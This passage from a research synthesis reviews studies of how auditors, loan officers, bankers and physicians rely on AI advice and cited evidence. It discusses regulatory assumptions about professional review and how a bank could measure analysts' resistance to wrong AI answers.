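In the closest study of financial professionals, *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested how auditors responded to vague and more specific explanations of evidence from either a human specialist or a computer system. Auditors tended to discount the system because it was a system when the explanation was vague. They relied more on the system's evidence and less on the human's when the explanation was more specific. Their greater reliance on the system resembles the higher adoption rate in the CORA study.

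*On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a dilemma about financial reporting, where people followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation and tended to discount it otherwise. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on a different influence, the auditor's professional self-image. Some auditors wrote about their strongest skills before receiving AI-supported advice.

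Research on lending has mostly varied the AI's advice or the instructions given to its users. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) report that loan underwriters made better decisions overall when they received a deliberately simplified AI signal, even though it contained less information. For example, an underwriter might see a risk band instead of an exact probability. If the same holds for citations, adding evidence to a credit memo could make decisions worse.

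How professionals are paid may affect whether they read an AI system's explanations as much as how the explanations are presented. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI system's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers. They were more willing to look when the researchers framed the explanations as purely financial. A bank therefore can't assume that its loan officers will want to read the explanations it links to.

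In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analyzed lending records instead of running an experiment. They found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI recommendations when a decision involved more soft information, such as an impression of the owner's character. An officer who only rereads the documents given to the model may therefore add less than one who has other information.

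A professional's approval can also influence whether the next person relies on the analysis. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, giving a banker the final say did not lower the quality of AI-generated investment advice. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. If the banker misses an error, her involvement may therefore make the customer more likely to act on it.

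More direct evidence may follow. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that gives loan officers an AI assistant and tests whether they follow it when it is more accurate and ignore it when it is less accurate. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on whether automation weakens auditors' motivation and then their judgement.

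### What may not carry over from medicine

A page that seems to support a wrong debt ratio could plausibly mislead an analyst as well. But a bank shouldn't assume that its analysts would resist wrong advice 35% or 92% of the time. A dermatologist has to judge whether a passage fits a description of a patient. An analyst can recalculate the ratio and get a definite answer, which should make arithmetic errors easier to catch. Choosing between adjusted and unadjusted EBITDA is more like the medical task, because page 41 may contain both figures and appear to support either.

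Doctors and credit analysts also work under different conditions. A credit memo usually goes to an approver, who may catch any errors or assume that the analyst already has. Doctors often learn within days whether a treatment worked, while a loan may take years to default, so analysts have fewer chances to learn when the assistant is unreliable.

A bank could measure its own rates by having analysts work out a ratio first, then showing them the assistant's answer with a page that supports it or only matches the topic. It would need a fair number of cases. To estimate a resistance rate to within 10 percentage points, the usual formula gives:

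1.96² × 0.5² / 0.1² ≈ 96 decisions

Only decisions where the analyst starts out right and the assistant is wrong count towards the 96. In the CORA study, 48 of 736 decisions met this condition, and at the same rate the bank would need about 1,470 decisions in total. If it planted errors in half of the cases and analysts were right unaided 70% of the time, it would need about 274. The real number would be somewhat higher because answers from the same analyst tend to be similar. Comparing two kinds of citation would take roughly twice as many decisions.

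### Rules that rely on professional review

In its fourth criterion for decision support, the FDA assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation need not rely primarily on the software. The CORA physicians had much of what such a review requires, since they were qualified, faced no emergency and had the source text in front of them. They examined every citation and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Being able to review the basis for a recommendation therefore does not ensure that the review will catch an error.

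The criterion still has some use. When physicians found no support for CORA's wrong answer, they kept their correct one in 23 of 25 cases, and their total errors fell from 215 to 128. A rule that kept such a tool out of clinics because its users sometimes defer to it could cause more errors than it prevented. The criterion also concerns what the software is for, so a poor resistance rate would not by itself make a product a medical device.

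The results bear more directly on the evidence that regulators and hospitals ask for. A product whose developer reports only an increase in average accuracy could have a resistance rate of 35% or 92%. A usability test that includes planted errors and reports both reliance rates would supply some of the evidence that the FDA has left unspecified. Hussain's result suggests also testing the validation summaries on the agency's list by asking clinicians afterwards what they learned from them.

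European law requires the person who oversees a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse with flawed advice, which suggests that awareness is a weak defence. The traffic-light trial and the field experiment with loan officers offer more encouraging evidence for changing what people see, or what their employer asks of them, when they decide.

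A bank or hospital usually can't tell from its records whether a professional reviewed an answer well or simply deferred to the assistant. A log might show that a loan officer opened both cited pages, spent two minutes on them and approved the draft, but the CORA physicians who switched to a wrong answer would have left much the same record. The organisation could learn more by asking professionals to record their own answer before they see the assistant's, as the physicians did. This takes extra time, but a random sample of cases would be enough to estimate how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice, if someone later establishes which answers were right.
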